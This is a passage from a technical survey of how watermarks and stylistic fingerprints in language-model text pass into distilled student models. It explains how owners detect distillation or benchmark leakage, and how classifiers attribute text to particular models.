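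The 1 in the formula counts the true key itself, so p cannot fall below 1/1,000 even when the true key beats every decoy. A p-value of one in a million would need 999,999 decoys and about 450,000 GPU-hours.

The guarantee holds on average over randomly drawn keys, but an owner uses one particular key against every suspect. The researchers checked each of the 1,000 keys against the 43 public models at three temperatures, with the threshold at 5 percent. The median key raised a false alarm in 4.3 percent of cases, and the worst key in 23 to 26 percent, depending on the window size. By chance alone, the worst key would rarely exceed about 13.5 percent in a check of this size. As with the 2024 test, the owner needs to check its key on innocent models before using it on suspects.

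### Results for 1,200 students

For the main experiment, the researchers used the same DeepSeek teacher with TextSeal's two-key watermark. They trained students of 24 architectures, from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, each on 1,900 marked traces. They trained up to 50 students per architecture, or about 1,200 for each window size. The table compares the new test with the closed, unsupervised version of the 2024 test on the same answers.

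| Window size k | False positive rate | Students detected, new test | Students detected, 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 86% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 1% | 78% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 1% | 65% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 45% | 1.3% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the new test counts a student as detected only if the true key scores higher than all 999 decoys. It detected 45 percent of students even with three-token windows, where the 2024 test found almost nothing.

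The main comparison leaves out entropy weights, which would have improved the 2024 test's results. In a smaller comparison with 50 students, at a 0.1 percent false positive rate, these weights raised the 2024 test's detection rate from 28 to 60 percent with one-token windows. With three-token windows, its rate stayed at 2 percent, while the new test's rate was 84 percent.

The researchers attribute most of the misses to students that failed to learn mathematics. If so, a developer could escape detection only by giving up the ability that made distillation worthwhile. The most extreme results fit this explanation. With one-token windows, the new test caught every Qwen3-4B-Instruct student, which scored about 89 percent on GSM8K, but only 2 percent of the SmolLM2-135M base students, which scored about 1 percent. But high scores did not guarantee detection. With three-token windows, the test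 caught only 24 percent of the Qwen3-8B-Base students, even though they scored 87 percent.

With one-token windows, the 2024 test did better than the new test on students built from Google's Gemma models. It detected 88 percent of the Gemma-2-2B students at the 0.1 percent rate, compared with 7 percent for the new test. These students scored about 11 percent on GSM8K, so they had learned some of the teacher's word choices without learning much mathematics.

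The new test also works for other watermarks. With SynthID-Text and three-token windows, it detected 78 percent of 50 students at the 0.1 percent rate, while the 2024 test detected 4 percent. The experiments did not include four-token windows.

### Temperature, marked share and adapter size

The remaining experiments used Qwen2.5-3B students. Unless stated otherwise, the detection rates below are for a 1 percent false positive rate and three-token windows.

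A distiller who can set the teacher's temperature can weaken the mark by lowering the temperature. The tester may not know which temperature the distiller used, so the researchers kept the temperature for the reference texts at 1.0.

| Temperature of the training traces | New test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 93% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 2% |

With one-token windows, the new test still detected every student at a temperature of 0.5, while the 2024 test detected 7 percent.

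The share of marked traces mattered even more. When the researchers replaced some of the 1,900 marked traces with unmarked ones from the same teacher, the new test did no better than chance if 10 percent or less were marked. It detected more than 90 percent of students only when at least 75 percent of the traces were marked. The 2024 test detected no more than 2 percent of students at any share tested. Neither test flagged any of the 50 control students trained only on unmarked traces.

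Detection also depended on the *rank* of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many parameters it adds. The new test detected 16 percent of students at rank 16 and all of them at rank 512. The number of passes through the data had less effect, and the test detected 78 percent of students after a single pass. Rank 512 was the default in these experiments and is large for LoRA, so the main results come from conditions that favour detection.

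### Asking about the wrong subject

The tester has to guess which of the teacher's abilities the developer copied. The researchers took 100 students trained on OpenR1-Math, a public collection of math problems, and tested them with questions from five sources. They rebuilt both tests for each source. The table shows detection rates with one-token windows.

| Source of the questions | New test | 2024 test |
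|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, new problems | 100% | 49% |
| MATH, competition problems | 74% | 49% |
| GSM8K, school problems | 14% | 13% |
| Programming | 5% | 19% |
| General chat | 1% | 4% |

A negative result therefore reveals little about a suspect's training in other subjects, and the new test almost failed even on easier mathematics. The 2024 test did better on programming and chat, probably because it checks for individual windows, and common ones occur in every subject. Sander and colleagues similarly found that a mark learned from English text was faintly detectable in French and Spanish.

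Detection also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each question. In the main experiment, the tester used the same system prompt that the students had trained with, which a real tester might not know. With a neutral system prompt, three-token windows and a 0.1 percent false positive rate, the new test detected 45 percent of students on new OpenR1-Math problems. With the matching prompt, it detected 80 to 88 percent of students in comparable groups.

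### Changing the student after distillation

Ordinary compression did not hide the trace. Storing the weights in eight bits or deleting the smallest 10 percent of them lowered the new test's detection rate by at most three percentage points. Harsher compression hid the trace better but damaged the student. For example, deleting 30 percent of the weights cut the detection rate to 26 percent and the GSM8K score from about 71 to 29 percent.

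The trace also survived *reinforcement learning*, in which the student tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The new test detected every student trained this way on mathematics, logic puzzles or instruction-following, at a 5 percent false positive rate. However, each group contained only 10 to 20 students, and the training moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.05 to 0.25, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiments. A developer's full-scale reinforcement learning could change a model far more.

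Further fine-tuning on unmarked text reduced detection much more. With one-token windows, the new test had detected every student, but it detected only 1 percent after two passes over 1,900 code and science traces. After 1,206 mathematics traces in eight languages, it detected 16 percent. The 2024 test did better in both cases, at 15 and 34 percent. A developer who went on to teach the student other subjects could therefore unintentionally make it harder to detect.

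The open-model test still flagged at least 82 percent of such students when it used the exact traces they had trained on, but its detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points on new prompts. *Watermark Basins* argues from the first result that these students never leave their basin. It concedes in its appendix that the result shows lasting memory of those traces and does not show that the watermark survives in the weights.

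Rewriting the traces before training was just as effective. The researchers had a Qwen model rephrase the reasoning while preserving the final answers. After moderate rewriting, the new test detected no more than 15 percent of students at any window size. Students trained on the rewritten traces also averaged more than 77 percent on GSM8K, compared with 68 to 69 percent for those trained on the originals. Each figure comes from at most 20 students.

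### Why 10 percent was enough in 2024

In 2024, Sander and colleagues used only a student model's answers to detect that it had been trained on watermarked text, even when just 10 percent of its training data was marked. The average p-value was about 10⁻⁵. Neither of the 2026 tests could do this at the same share, but the 2024 and 2026 set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
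| Watermark | Green list, bonus of 3 | TextSeal, distortion-free |
| Window size | 2 | 3 |
| Training text | 100,000 short instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens | 1,900 mathematics traces, roughly 6 million tokens |
| Marked text at a 10% share | 1.4 million tokens | 190 traces, roughly 0.6 million tokens |
| Training | All parameters, 3,000 steps | LoRA adapter, about 360 steps |
| Student | Llama-1-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
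| Tokens scored | 600,000 | About 1 million |

(The 2026 token counts assume that the traces were as long as those in TextSeal's experiment with the same teacher.)

The 2026 tests scored more tokens, so the number of tokens cannot explain the difference. Scoring more tokens would not have helped the 2024 test either. Its detection rate peaked at about half a million tokens and then fell, because later tokens added more noise than evidence.

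The type of watermark probably explains little. When the researchers used a green-list watermark with a bonus of 2 in the 2026 set-up, the 2024 test detected it slightly less often than it detected TextSeal. They did not try the 2024 bonus of 3, which would have left a stronger mark.

The longer window and the smaller amount of marked text both make detection harder, but they do not fully explain the low detection rate. With two-token windows and every trace marked, the 2024 test still detected only 25 percent of the Qwen students. Those students were trained on roughly 6 million marked tokens, more than four times as many as the 2024 student with a 10 percent share of marked text.

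The training method is a more likely cause. The 2024 training updated every parameter of the student and took about eight times as many steps. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, switching to a form of LoRA cut the z-score by almost half.

The text itself also affects detection. To compare teachers, the researchers trained students of three other models for eight passes instead of three. With three-token windows, the 2024 test detected 87 percent of the students of Llama-3.1-8B and 74 percent of those of QwQ-32B, but only 10 percent of those of gpt-oss-120B. The Llama students' answers were the most repetitive: 92 percent of their two-word contexts occurred more than once, compared with 65 percent for the gpt-oss students. No experiment has yet varied the differences between the 2024 and 2026 set-ups one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

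## Marks designed to pass into student models

Operators designed the watermarks described so far to identify documents, and students absorb them as a side effect. An owner mainly concerned about distillation can design a mark for students to learn. Such a mark has to favour the same choices repeatedly. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) shows this with robot controllers, which produce movements instead of text. One mark left no repeating pattern in the robot's actions, and the detector scored 0.50 to 0.51 on a student that imitated them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For another mark, which took its biases from a small fixed table, the detector scored 0.74 to 0.87. In text, repeated biases can lower quality, so it matters which tokens carry them.

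### Aiming the bonus at the student

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, changed the green-list scheme to favour the tokens from which a student would learn the most about the green list. They use "fingerprint" to mean a planted mark rather than an unplanned habit. Their method adapts *antidistillation sampling*, which makes a teacher's text harmful to students that train on it.

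Their goal is to raise the probability that the student gives to green tokens after training. The owner doesn't know which model the student will be, so a smaller open model, the *proxy*, stands in for it. At each position the proxy gives token t a probability q_t, and the total probability of the green list S is

L = Σ_{t ∈ S} q_t

Suppose the proxy trains on a single token t. The training step moves its parameters in the direction that raises log q_t fastest. The resulting change in L is proportional to the inner product of two gradients:

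Δ_t = ⟨∇ log q_t, ∇L⟩

This is positive if learning to write t also makes green tokens more likely. Calculating it exactly would take a separate backward pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, at every position, so Xu and colleagues looked for a shortcut through the logits. Raising the logit of token i raises q_i at the rate q_i(1 − q_i) and lowers every other probability q_j at the rate q_i q_j. Adding up these effects over the green list gives

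∂L/∂z_i = q_i(1[i ∈ S] − L)

where 1[i ∈ S] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one.

The approximation comes next. A model's logits share parameters, so training on one token disturbs the logits of others in complicated ways. Xu and colleagues assume that every logit responds equally strongly to training and that changing one leaves the rest alone. Under this assumption, training on t raises its own logit and lowers each logit in proportion to that token's probability. The lowering is the same whichever token t is, so it adds the same constant to every Δ_t. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the constant can be dropped, leaving the score

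s_t = q_t(1[t ∈ S] − L)

The teacher adds λ times this score to each logit before sampling, where λ sets the strength of the mark. Xu and colleagues prove that the approximation is exact if training changes only the proxy's final linear layer. Training also changes deeper layers in real students, so the score is only a rough approximation for them.

In the toy model, "clear" and "striking" are green, so L is 0.35. The table assumes that the proxy and the teacher have the same probabilities. The last two columns compare a bonus of 2 for every green token with a score-based bonus at λ = 6.3. Both give a green share of 0.80.

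| Token | Original probability | Score | Probability with equal bonus | Probability with score-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | −0.175 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| clear (green) | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| mixed | 0.15 | −0.0525 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| striking (green) | 0.05 | 0.0325 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The equal bonus more than doubles the probability of "striking", to which the model gives a low probability here. The score-based bonus leaves "striking" at about 5 percent and puts the extra probability on "clear". A small increase in the logit of "clear" raises the green total six times as much as the same increase in the logit of "striking".

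The difference is greater where the next token is almost certain. Suppose "Obama" is red and has a probability of 0.99, while one green token and one other red token have 0.005 each. An equal bonus of 6 cuts the probability of "Obama" to 33 percent, while the score-based bonus at λ = 140 leaves it at 97 percent. In the experiments, these two strengths reduced the teacher's accuracy on mathematics problems about equally. At λ = 140, the damage comes from positions where several tokens are plausible. For example, the toy teacher would almost always write "clear".

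### Tests on mathematics, dialogue and code

For mathematics and dialogue, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student was either the proxy model or Llama-3.2-3B, which represented an architecture the owner had not anticipated. The teacher answered 7,473 GSM8K problems and 8,192 OASST1 prompts. For code, similar models worked on 674 MBPP programming tasks. The mark used a two-token window and a green list of half the vocabulary. The students trained with LoRA.

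To test a student, the owner gives it many unfinished texts with different final windows. With open access, the owner averages the probability that the student gives to green tokens. With closed access, the owner samples one token after each text and counts the green ones. The p-value is

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

where n is the number of texts, g the observed green share and γ the expected share of 0.5. This formula is deliberately cautious. With 10,000 texts and a green share of 0.52, it gives 0.0003, compared with about 0.00003 for the binomial test.

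The main tests were unsupervised, but the owner knew more than in the 2024 experiments because the unfinished texts came from new answers to the same questions that were in the student's training data. On GSM8K, at equal teacher accuracy, the score-based bonus gave a p-value of 0.01, and the plain green list gave 0.09. The score-based bonus also offered the better trade-off between detection and quality on OASST1 and MBPP. Xu and colleagues measured quality on OASST1 by the probability that the unmarked teacher assigned to the text, and on MBPP by the number of programs that passed their tests.

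The score-based mark also outperformed the plain green list when the student was an unanticipated model, Llama. Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on each kind of marked GSM8K answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In closed, unsupervised tests of Llama students, a threshold just strict enough to flag none of the unmarked group detected 55 percent of the students with the score-based mark and 24 percent of those with the plain green list. A group of 100 is too small to confirm a very low false positive rate, since a test that wrongly flags 3 percent of unmarked students would flag none of 100 about one time in twenty.

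The method had less of an advantage when the owner had the exact training texts. In those supervised tests, the two marks performed about equally on MBPP, and on GSM8K when the student differed from the proxy. Mixing unmarked answers with the marked ones weakened both marks. The score-based mark still usually performed better, except when only a small share of the answers were marked. In that case, neither mark left much evidence in unsupervised tests.

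Both marks reduce text quality. At the strength used for the 55 percent result, the teacher solved 67 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with about 80 percent under a weaker version of the mark. In the dilution experiment it solved only 52 percent. The strongest settings produced mistakes and repetition. Few customers would accept such losses, and Xu and colleagues expect providers to apply the mark only to streams of requests that look like distillation. When the student matched the proxy, training on the marked answers hardly reduced the student's accuracy, so a distiller might not notice the mark from those scores. The provider also has to run the proxy alongside the teacher for every token.

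Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, found independently that an equal bonus lowers text quality more than necessary. They studied marks that an owner trains into its own model so that it can recognise copies. The marks appear only when the model writes in French. An equal bonus of 4 reduced accuracy on French tests only slightly, from 64 to 61 percent. But when the model wrote stories, perplexity rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and GPT-5's average rating of the text fell from 7.8 to 3.7 out of 10. An earlier evaluation did not detect this damage, partly because the figure reported as perplexity was the model's average entropy.

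Hwang and colleagues then gave the bonus only to green tokens whose logits were close to the highest one. In the toy model, with a cut-off of 1, "clear" would get the bonus because its logit is 0.51 below that of "good", but "striking" would not because its logit is 2.30 below. With this restriction, perplexity rose by 2 and 4 percent at two settings, compared with 11 and 25 percent when the bonus went to randomly chosen green tokens with the same total probability. The restricted mark is too sparse to detect reliably in one short answer, so the owner has to combine many answers. That works for testing a model, but not for checking a single document.

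### A watermark carried by expert routing

Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a *router* sends each token through only a few of them. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) placed a watermark inside three experts. They wanted the watermark to survive theft of the model's weights, since a thief can run the model without the owner's sampling software.

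1. **Choosing.** A secret seed selects one green list, covering a quarter of the vocabulary, and three experts in different layers from the second half of the model. The experts come from the middle of the usage ranking. Rarely used ones see too few tokens to learn the bias, and heavily used ones handle inputs too varied for it to take hold.
2. **Training.** The owner trains only these experts. Where the router uses one of them, the target is the model's normal distribution with a bonus for green tokens. Everywhere else, the target is the normal distribution.
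3. **Detection.** The owner runs a suspect text through the marked model to find the positions where the router would have used a chosen expert. In the two models studied most closely, these were just over a third of all positions. The owner counts the green tokens that follow them and computes

z = (H − Σ μ_t) / √(Σ μ_t(1 − μ_t))

Here H is the number of green tokens, and μ_t is the total probability that the unmarked model gives to green tokens at position t. This correction matters because the green list never changes, so a text could contain many green tokens just because of its subject. Te Lintelo and colleagues set the detection threshold by scoring unmarked text rather than converting z into a p-value. They used four kinds of text (human writing and text from the unmarked model, a fine-tuned copy of it and another model family), found the threshold that gave a 1 percent false positive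 rate on each, and chose the strictest.

Across eight models, the test detected an average of 92.5 percent of marked 300-token texts. To see whether the mark would pass to a student without experts, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a *dense* model that uses all its parameters for every token, on text from two marked teachers, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each teacher had continued 40,000 openings of web pages. The test flagged 79.2 percent of the texts from OLMoE's students and 81.1 percent of those from DeepSeek's. For students of the unmarked teachers, the rates were 1.4 and 1.3 percent.

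These are rates for single texts, so combining several texts could give much stronger evidence about a student. The fixed green list probably explains why the mark passed on so well, since Gu and colleagues' students also learned a fixed list almost perfectly. The experiment does not show whether the student learned to favour green tokens everywhere or only in the contexts that trigger the chosen experts, because either would produce a high score. te Lintelo and colleagues reason that the mark could survive only if the student learned to favour them in those contexts. A fixed list is also easier to discover, because someone with enough marked text could look for unusually common words, though the researchers did not test that attack.

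The watermark raised the perplexity of the teachers' text by 11.6 to 16.0 percent. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 0.4 percentage points, although the loss on programming tasks was 1.8 points. Among attacks that did not modify the stolen model, rewriting the text with another model was the most effective, reducing detection of the teachers' own text to 35 percent for OLMoE and 57 percent for DeepSeek.

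A mark stored in a model's weights can pass through more than one generation of models. *GenoTrace* (2026) gives an example from models that write DNA sequences. A teacher that had learned a watermark from its own training data passed it to its students, and the detector flagged 94 to 97 percent of their outputs. It also flagged 6.5 to 14.5 percent of control students' outputs, so a tester would need such controls to interpret the result.

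Tying a mark to individual neurons has worked less well so far. *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a forum post, describes a teacher trained to shift the probabilities of 256 tokens whenever a chosen neuron is active. The mark was clear in a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities. A student trained on sampled text gave p-values of 0.01 and 0.04, too high to meet the threshold the experimenters had set.

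### Marks carried by conversational behaviour

All these marks depend on counts or probabilities of individual tokens. The main experiment in *Asking Back* used a conversational habit instead. The researchers gave the teacher a hidden instruction to end each answer with a question about the user's purpose or situation. The instruction requires no change to the sampling software, and a student can learn the habit by imitating the answers.

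The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The students were small base models of about one billion parameters from the Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families, which had not been trained as assistants. Each student trained on 3,009 answers and then responded to 561 new prompts without the hidden instruction. Another language model judged whether each response contained the habit, and it agreed well with human judges. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the habit, averaged over three training runs for each student.

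| Training answers | Teacher | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Question requested in about 20% of answers | 17.9 | 15.5 | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| Question requested in every answer | 90.9 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 41.1 |

When the instruction applied to every answer, the students showed the habit 88.9, 80.9 and 45.2 percent as often as the teacher. At the lower density, all three model families learned the habit from only 582 marked examples. OLMo asked such questions more often than the teacher did, and the researchers have not tested an explanation for this.

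They also tried a less conspicuous habit, adding a sentence of conditional advice, such as one beginning "In practice, this works best when". When about 20 percent of the training answers had this habit, such a sentence appeared in 11.7 percent of Gemma's responses, 6.7 percent of OLMo's and 7.4 percent of Qwen's. These rates are four to eight times those of students trained on unmarked answers.

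Such habits are easy to detect, but like unplanned habits they are weak proof that a model trained on the teacher's output, since many assistants that did not also ask follow-up questions. The control students here came from base models and trained on the same teacher's unmarked answers, so they do not represent the range of assistants an owner might investigate.

A distiller who noticed the habit could also delete the final question from each answer before training. The study did not test this or any other rewriting of the answers. It did test paraphrased user prompts, which reduced how often the teacher showed the habit from 90.9 to 60.4 percent. Gemma students trained on those answers showed it in 34 to 58 percent of responses, depending on the training run.

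To measure the effect on users, the researchers asked 20 members of their laboratory to talk with marked and unmarked versions of an assistant. The unmarked version received an average rating of 3.55 on a five-point scale, and the marked versions' averages were within 0.2 points of that. The marked versions used the habits in only 20 or 50 percent of answers. Transfer was strongest when the assistant asked a question after every answer, and the study doesn't show how users would react to that.

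### Watermarked benchmarks

Benchmark owners can also use marks that models inherit to detect whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data. After such a leak, the model's score no longer measures its ability. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* proposes rewording the questions with a green-list watermark before release, so that a reading-mode test can reveal the leak. In one example, an unfinished sentence about acceleration became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73 percent of the tokens are green. A developer can run the test privately and publish the p-value beside the model's score.

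The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models for 10,000 steps and inserted the questions at up to 16 of those steps. To test accuracy, they surrounded the questions with different wording from the leaked version. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, and the p-value.

| Exposures to the questions | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU sample (325,000 tokens) |
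|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3, p = 0.001 | +3.1, p = 0.06 | +5.1, p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | +9.5, p = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.9, p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | +10.2, p below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2, p below 10⁻¹² | +24.9, p below 10⁻¹² | +23.5, p below 10⁻¹² |

A gain of about 10 points was unmistakable on all three benchmarks. Smaller gains were harder to detect on the shortest benchmark, which has fewer tokens for the test to score. The p-value tracked the amount of cheating more closely than the number of exposures. To gain about 6 points on MMLU, the model with 1 billion parameters needed 4 exposures, the one with 360 million needed 8, and the one with 135 million needed 16. At that point, all three gave p-values near 10⁻⁵.

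Longer windows made detection easier here, although they made it harder in the distillation experiments. After 16 exposures to ARC-Easy, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ with no window, 10⁻²⁶ with a one-token window and 10⁻³⁹ with a two-token window. The green share of the predictions was 53 percent in every case, probably because the models had memorised the particular questions. The p-values differed because longer windows left more distinct combinations to count, 47,000 instead of 5,000.

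Weaker marks can go undetected. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a competing method, tested this approach with a bonus of 2 instead of 4 and four repetitions of the questions. The test gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13 on two contaminated benchmarks, while the competing method detected the contamination.

Rewording had little effect on the benchmarks' usefulness. Three Llama models scored about the same on the original and reworded ARC-Easy questions and kept the same ranking, even when 80 percent of the tokens were green. On MMLU, the smallest model's score rose from 38 to 42 percent, but rewording without a watermark had the same effect. Some questions lost their meaning, especially in mathematics and physics. Rewording with a 70-billion-parameter model fixed some of these failures, but that model needed a bonus of 8 to produce as many green tokens as the 8-billion-parameter model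 did with a bonus of 2.

The method works best against accidental leaks, because a developer who wants to cheat can reword the questions again or train the model only to predict the answers, which carry no mark. The test also works best when the suspect model and the rewording model use the same tokenizer. Otherwise, the owner can score only the tokens in both vocabularies.

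## Recognising which model wrote a text

A watermark's owner chooses its pattern in advance. Text without a watermark also contains patterns that point to its author, but a tester has to find them by comparing many examples. The usual tool is a *classifier*, a program trained on texts labelled by author to predict who or what most likely wrote a new one.

Early work borrowed its methods from the study of human authorship. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, counted short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech in published collections of human and machine text. A standard classifier could separate ChatGPT, Claude and human writers in one collection using only these counts. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed texts and wrong attributions, was 0.94 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for Claude. Models from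 one family often had similar fingerprints. For example, Llama models of different sizes used parts of speech in nearly the same proportions.

### The classification experiment

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how recognisable models are under controlled conditions. They gave every model in a group the same prompts, so the subject of a text could not reveal which model wrote it. They collected 11,000 responses from each model and used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

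Their classifier was a *text-embedding* model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that captures much of its content and style. They added a final layer with one output for each candidate author and fine-tuned the model to give the true author the highest probability. The classifier used only the first 512 tokens of each response.

| Candidates | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models: GPT-4o (ChatGPT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1% | 20% |
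| Four small assistants: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral | 96.3% | 25% |
| The base models behind those four assistants | 87.3% | 25% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters | 59.8% | 25% |

Models in the same family were much harder to tell apart. For the closest pair, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the classifier was right only 63.1 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. But it distinguished the smallest Qwen assistant from its base model 96.8 percent of the time, so the training that turns a base model into an assistant changes its writing a great deal.

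The classifiers also worked on new kinds of prompts. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the four small assistants apart on one of four prompt collections and tested them on the other three, where accuracy was between 88 and 99 percent. Asking the assistants for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3 to 93.0 percent, and asking for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4 percent.

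### Words, format and content

To locate the signal, Sun and colleagues altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier read | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
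| Formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Most of the signal survives when the words are shuffled, so much of it lies in how often a model uses each word. Claude wrote even very common words like "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models did. Shuffling the letters destroys most of the signal, because all the models use letters in almost identical proportions.

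Small differences in word frequency become strong evidence when combined. Suppose one model uses a certain word 5 percent of the time and another uses it 4 percent of the time. In a 300-word response, the expected counts are 15 and 12, but chance alone shifts each count by three or four, so this word alone is weak evidence of which model wrote the response. Twenty independent words with differences of that size would separate the two models by nearly four standard deviations.

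A much simpler classifier works on this principle. Sun and colleagues counted the single words and word pairs in each response, giving less weight to those that occur in many responses. They then used logistic regression, which computes a score for each candidate model m:

s_m = b_m + Σ_j w_mj x_j

where x_j is the weighted frequency of phrase j, w_mj is a learned weight for that phrase and model, and b_m is a constant. The candidate with the highest score is the predicted author. This method identified the five chat models 85.5 percent of the time.

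The phrases with the largest weights are those typical of each model. For ChatGPT they included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and for Claude "here", "according to" and "based on". Many of these phrases begin an answer or introduce the next point, and they can occur in text on any subject.

Formatting also helps identify which model wrote a text. Chat models mark bold type, headings and lists with *markdown*, a set of plain-text symbols. When Sun and colleagues kept these marks and replaced everything else with "xxx", the classifier still identified 73.1 percent of the chat models' responses. ChatGPT often put the key point of each list item in bold, while Claude used simple lists and often no headings at all. The base models mostly wrote plain text, so formatting was little help in telling them apart.

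Another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the paraphrases and translations, replacing much of the original wording. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' responses also differ in meaning, for example in how much detail and background they provide. Accuracy fell to 58.1 percent on summaries, which remove most of that detail. However, a paraphrase can also preserve a response's length, layout and many of its words, so the 91.4 percent accuracy does not reflect meaning alone.

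Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) separated these influences more carefully in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and trained simple classifiers on different kinds of evidence. Guessing at random among the eight models would be right 12.5 percent of the time. For the "stripped" version, they removed the opening and closing words, all formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

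| Evidence | Original | Stripped | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52% | 26% | 23% |
| Vocabulary statistics and grammar | 61% | 50% | 42% |
| Words and letter sequences | 80% | 68% | 54% |
| Text embedding | 66% | 51% | 42% |
| All combined | 81% | 67% | 56% |

Wording was the strongest single kind of evidence in all three versions. The embedding result also fell when only the surface of the text changed, so embeddings pick up style as well as meaning. But after both treatments, accuracy with all the evidence combined was still more than four times chance, which suggests that the choice of content carries part of the fingerprint.

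Paraphrasing could still make a classifier less accurate in use. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on paraphrased examples, which a tester may not have. In a related task, separating machine text from human text, a paraphrasing program lowered the F1 score of McGovern and colleagues' word-pattern classifier from 0.99 to 0.76.

### Why decoding settings leave little trace

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could recognise the settings used to sample a text. They generated responses from one Llama assistant with four methods: ordinary sampling, top-p, always taking the most likely token, and *top-k*, which samples from a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Accuracy was 59.6 percent for the two methods that were easiest to tell apart, where guessing would give 50 percent. For five temperatures between 0 and 1, it was 37.9 percent, where guessing would give 20 percent.

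The toy model from the beginning suggests why. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "good" after "The results were" from 50 to 68 percent. In another sentence, the same change would favour a different word that was already likely there. No particular word becomes more common everywhere, so the classifier has no stable pattern to learn. A tester with access to the model's probabilities would have an easier task, because they could check how often the text uses the most likely token.

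A habit such as opening with "certainly" affects the same word across many prompts. Unlike a watermark, it is in the model's learned probabilities before sampling, so ordinary changes to temperature or top-p leave most such habits in place.

### How training creates habits

Differences in training data explain much of the fingerprint. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained a classifier on a million texts from each of six base models and reached 85.0 percent accuracy, where chance is 16.7 percent. Some of the distinguishing features were left over from data preparation. For example, one model often wrote "XXXX", which web pages commonly use to hide telephone numbers and email addresses. Such leftovers may also explain why removing punctuation and formatting reduced the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifier much more on base models than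 on chat models.

Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. A classifier still identified which of three model sizes had written a text 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. For three models of equal size that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training texts, accuracy was 46.1 percent. It fell to 39.9 percent when only the initial weights differed. Chance differences in training therefore leave a faint fingerprint, although the classifier needed a million examples from each model to learn it.

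Assistants acquire further habits after this first stage. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two families of open models through their later training. Many differences in wording, layout and standard openings became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a base model on example answers. Later training on preferences and rewards made the models' answers more similar in meaning but more different in their headings, openings and closings. Distillation is usually done through supervised fine-tuning, so a student can acquire its teacher's habits during that stage.

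### Newer models and new versions

The original experiment used models from 2024, but Sun and colleagues' method also works on more recent ones. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of classifier on about 30,000 texts from each of five families, GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, using one version of each. They then tested it on three later versions and on new kinds of writing. They also tested their own method, ATLAS. Random guessing among the five families would be correct 20 percent of the time.

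| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' classifier | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of text, same versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text, same versions | 95.0% | 98.0% |
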